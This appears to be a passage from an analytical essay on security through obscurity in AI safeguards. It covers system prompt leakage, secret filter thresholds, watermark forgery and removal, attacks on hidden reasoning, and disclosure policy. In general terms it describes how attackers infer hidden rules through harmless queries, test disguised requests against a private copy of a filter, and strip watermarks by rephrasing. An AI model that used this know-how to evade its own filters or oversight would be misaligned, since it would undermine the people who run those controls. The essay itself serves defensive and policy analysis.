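OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP expects attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the app and observing the results, even if they never see the wording.

OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. It warns that someone who learned these figures could get around the limits, but that would work only if nothing besides the chatbot enforced them, which OWASP itself identifies as the underlying mistake. By contrast, anyone who knows the airline's receipt threshold can exploit it without persuading the chatbot to break a rule.

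Attackers can combine small disclosures about an app, as they do with logprobs. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) describes research by the security company Akamai on more than 170 deployed AI assistants. Some resisted direct requests for sensitive information but still revealed which tools they could use, what they would refuse and where their knowledge came from. Meiri argues that such details, obtained through harmless questions, can help someone design an attack for a particular app. This is plausible, but Meiri does not report how much more often such attacks succeed, and Akamai is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing.

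### Filters, watermarks and hidden reasoning

Anthropic publishes the general topics its filters cover, so it evidently does not rely on keeping them secret. Knowing that a filter covers virology does not give someone the answers it blocks.

Exact thresholds are more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to word a request that the filter will allow. But no study discussed here, including the one by Yao and colleagues, has accurately copied the decisions of a commercial filter.

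Keeping a watermark's rule secret protects against forgery much more than against removal, because people can often remove a watermark by rephrasing the text, without knowing the rule. Researchers have inferred the rules of watermarks on small open models well enough to forge the watermarks in some new text, but have not done so on a deployed service.

Hidden reasoning can contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer, so reading it may be harmful in itself. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated attacks that exploited the providers' failure to check where encrypted blocks came from, not a weakness in the encryption. These attacks no longer work.

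The table applies the five premises to each secret. "No evidence" means the published work discussed in these sections does not settle the point.

| Secret, and what it protects against | Protects only while unknown | Outputs depend on it | Queries reveal it accurately enough | Provider cannot prevent this in time | Knowing it removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model width: attacks on safeguards | No evidence | Holds | Held for some models in 2024 | Fails for models without logprobs | No evidence |
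| System prompt rules: misuse of an app | Holds for some rules | Holds | Often holds for meaning, less often for wording | Holds for rules that affect ordinary answers | Holds for some rules |
| Filter topics: dangerous requests | Fails | Holds | Holds in part | No evidence | Fails |
| Filter thresholds: dangerous requests | No evidence | Holds where blocks are visible | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
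| Watermark rule: forgery of new text | Holds | Holds | Holds in part for open models | No evidence | Holds in part |
| Watermark rule: removal | Fails | Holds | Holds in part for open models | No evidence | Fails, because removal is already easy |
| Hidden reasoning: release of dangerous information | Holds | Holds in part | Held in July 2026 | Fails for the known attacks | Holds |

Only rules in system prompts currently appear able to meet all five conditions, and only if they stop working once people know them. Evidence is most lacking on filter thresholds, which are probably the most important of these secrets for preventing dangerous use.

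### What secrecy achieves

Secrecy raises the cost of an attack even where it cannot prevent one. For example, Finlayson and colleagues' estimates suggest that OpenAI's 2024 restrictions raised the cost of extracting an output layer from hundreds of dollars to more than ten thousand. A wealthy competitor could still afford that, but many casual attackers could not. The attack also takes longer, which gives the provider time to notice and respond.

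Keeping a filter secret also denies attackers a private copy to practise on. Suppose one disguised request in 10,000 gets past a filter, and the provider bans an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker would need about 500 accounts on average to find a request that worked, and the provider could study every failure. With an accurate copy of the filter, the attacker could make the same 10,000 attempts in private and send the provider only the successful one. A less accurate copy would be less useful, because some requests that got past it would be blocked by the original.

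Hall and colleagues identify a further argument for secrecy, which they believe has no good parallel in computer security. Many AI systems make decisions using a measurable substitute for what their designers want. A filter, for instance, uses a score to stand in for actual danger. People who know the exact formula can write dangerous requests that get low scores, so publishing it could make the filter less effective, whereas a well-designed cipher works just as well after publication. Hall and colleagues nevertheless see important benefits in disclosing these substitute measures, because outsiders cannot properly understand a system without them.

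Weaknesses in AI systems may also be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that, for this reason, biosecurity might be a better comparison than computer security. Publishing a flaw in a web browser is useful because the developer can fix it and send everyone an update. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness in a filter, publishing it may help attackers more than defenders.

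### What hidden rules cost

Computer security specialists generally oppose reliance on secrecy because it also keeps out people who would report flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, built what they describe as the first game-theoretic model of this argument. In the model, honest researchers report the flaws they find, and criminals exploit them. Each person chooses which system to examine, and the expected gain is

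U = zVP − k

where V is the value of the system as a target, z reflects how much that person gains from a success, P is the probability of finding a flaw before anyone else, and k is the cost of examining the system. P depends on the person's skill and on who else is looking. The cost k is zero for an open system and positive for a closed one.

Suppose a flaw is worth £2,000 to an honest researcher and £50,000 to a criminal. Each has a 20% chance of finding it first, and secrecy adds £1,000 to the cost of looking.

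| Person | Expected gain, open system | Expected gain, closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest researcher | £400 | −£600 |
| Criminal | £10,000 | £9,000 |

Secrecy makes searching for flaws unprofitable for honest researchers but barely affects criminals. Park and Park prove more generally that, when enough people are looking for flaws, criminals are more likely to find them first in a closed system than in an open one, and honest researchers are less likely to.

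When few people are looking, a closed system might never be examined. If an average of five people independently choose to examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. With an average of one, it is about 37%. A major provider's filter will attract plenty of attention, but an obscure company's chatbot may not, so secrecy could protect the chatbot for longer.

Applying the theorem to AI safeguards requires some caution. Park and Park's idea of openness includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, so publishing technical details alone might not produce the same result. At least some honest researchers must also be able to examine the open system at no cost. The model ends when somebody finds a flaw, on the assumption that an honest finder will try to get it fixed.

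Park and Park acknowledge that AI tools now find software flaws faster than developers can fix them. They argue that this could strengthen their result, because honest researchers gain less from reporting flaws that nobody fixes. But the backlog also makes the result less reassuring, since an honest researcher's discovery protects no one until the provider acts on it.

Restrictions on querying can discourage auditors more than attackers. The distillers Anthropic described used fraudulent accounts, whereas academics usually have to follow the terms of service and stay within a budget. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into vulnerabilities, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. A lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works.

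People who infer a model's hidden rules can evade useful ones, but they can also expose harmful or faulty ones. Outside audits have revealed censorship that Perplexity had missed in its own model, and system prompts that worked against users' interests.

Kerckhoffs also thought that defenders needed to understand attacks. According to a passage quoted in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, officers would keep making mistakes that endangered their keys until they learned to decrypt messages themselves.

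### Safeguards that work when attackers know the design

The simplest way to reduce reliance on secrecy is to enforce a rule outside the model. If the airline's payment system rejects any refund above £200, the limit holds even if a passenger has read the chatbot's instructions or persuaded it to ignore them. OWASP recommends this approach for permissions and other critical controls because ordinary software can apply them consistently and leave a record that can be audited. OWASP also recommends giving each AI agent only the access it needs for its task.

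OWASP has since extended its advice beyond system prompts. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "hidden context exposure" among the risks in the 2026 edition. This category also covers tool definitions, user roles and retrieved policies. The training company SecureFlag, in its account of the category, tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover all this material.

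Random checks can make a rule effective even when it is public. The airline could announce that its payment system picks one claim in five at random, whatever the amount, and asks for a receipt. A fraudster who knew this rule would still not know which claims the airline would check, and learning one choice would reveal nothing about the next. Someone who made ten false claims would have an 89% chance of facing at least one check.

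Digital signatures could bring watermarks closer to Kerckhoffs's principle, but Milis and colleagues consider the existing designs impractical. They propose publishing one of two keys so that outsiders can use a detector, an idea that dates back to 1997 work on video watermarks. They acknowledge that the security of their scheme comes from secrecy rather than cryptography.

A service can protect hidden reasoning with ordinary encryption, whose methods are public. It can also tie each encrypted block to one account and conversation. This check works even if attackers know about it, provided they cannot fake the information it relies on.

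Cryptographers routinely test designs openly. Hall and colleagues describe competitions run by the US standards agency NIST, in which candidates must publish their designs so that anyone can try to break them. Companies then use the winning methods, even in products whose overall design is secret. A provider could similarly use a published filter design and keep some settings private, but this would help only if the filter still worked reasonably well after someone discovered those settings.

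A payment system can check a refund against a £200 limit, but no comparable check can determine whether a request is dangerous. The same chemistry question might come from a student or a poisoner, and the wording may not show which. Anthropic's restricted access for verified organisations partly addresses this because it is based on who is asking, but a filter is still needed to judge the request itself.

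### How much providers should disclose

Recent proposals mostly separate a safeguard's general design from the details that would help someone defeat it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing the design, evaluation methods, governance arrangements and general hazards of an AI system. It recommends sharing filter thresholds, the prompts used in security tests and known ways around the safeguards only through trusted channels.

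*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) seems to take a stronger position, concluding from experience in computer security that security through obscurity "will not work for AI". But it also recommends telling the people who can fix a specific vulnerability before announcing it more widely. It considers general information about risks safe to publish, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. In practice, the two proposals are similar, since both would keep some details secret but not everything.

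A vulnerability report can become public after the provider fixes the vulnerability, but *Blueprints of Trust* sets no date for releasing a filter's thresholds. Keeping a threshold secret permanently is harder to justify if it no longer affects current systems, although an old threshold could reveal something about its successor.

The rules in California and the European Union also allow redactions. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law firm ZwillGen lists public safety as another ground for redacting documents the law requires.

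The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide them on request to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. They also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but may remove information that would weaken a safeguard or expose commercial secrets.

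This arrangement allows some outside scrutiny without giving attackers the same information, but it depends on the regulator having enough specialists to examine what it receives. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting expected the obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies and recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also described the code as voluntary, since companies may comply with the underlying law in other ways.

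Providers already disclose some information selectively, as Anthropic does with its filter categories. When a company withholds details on security grounds, as OpenAI did after the July distillation campaign, outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal protects the public, the company's business or both. The European code does not settle this, because the measure that lets companies remove safety details and commercial secrets does not require them to say which reason applies to each removal.
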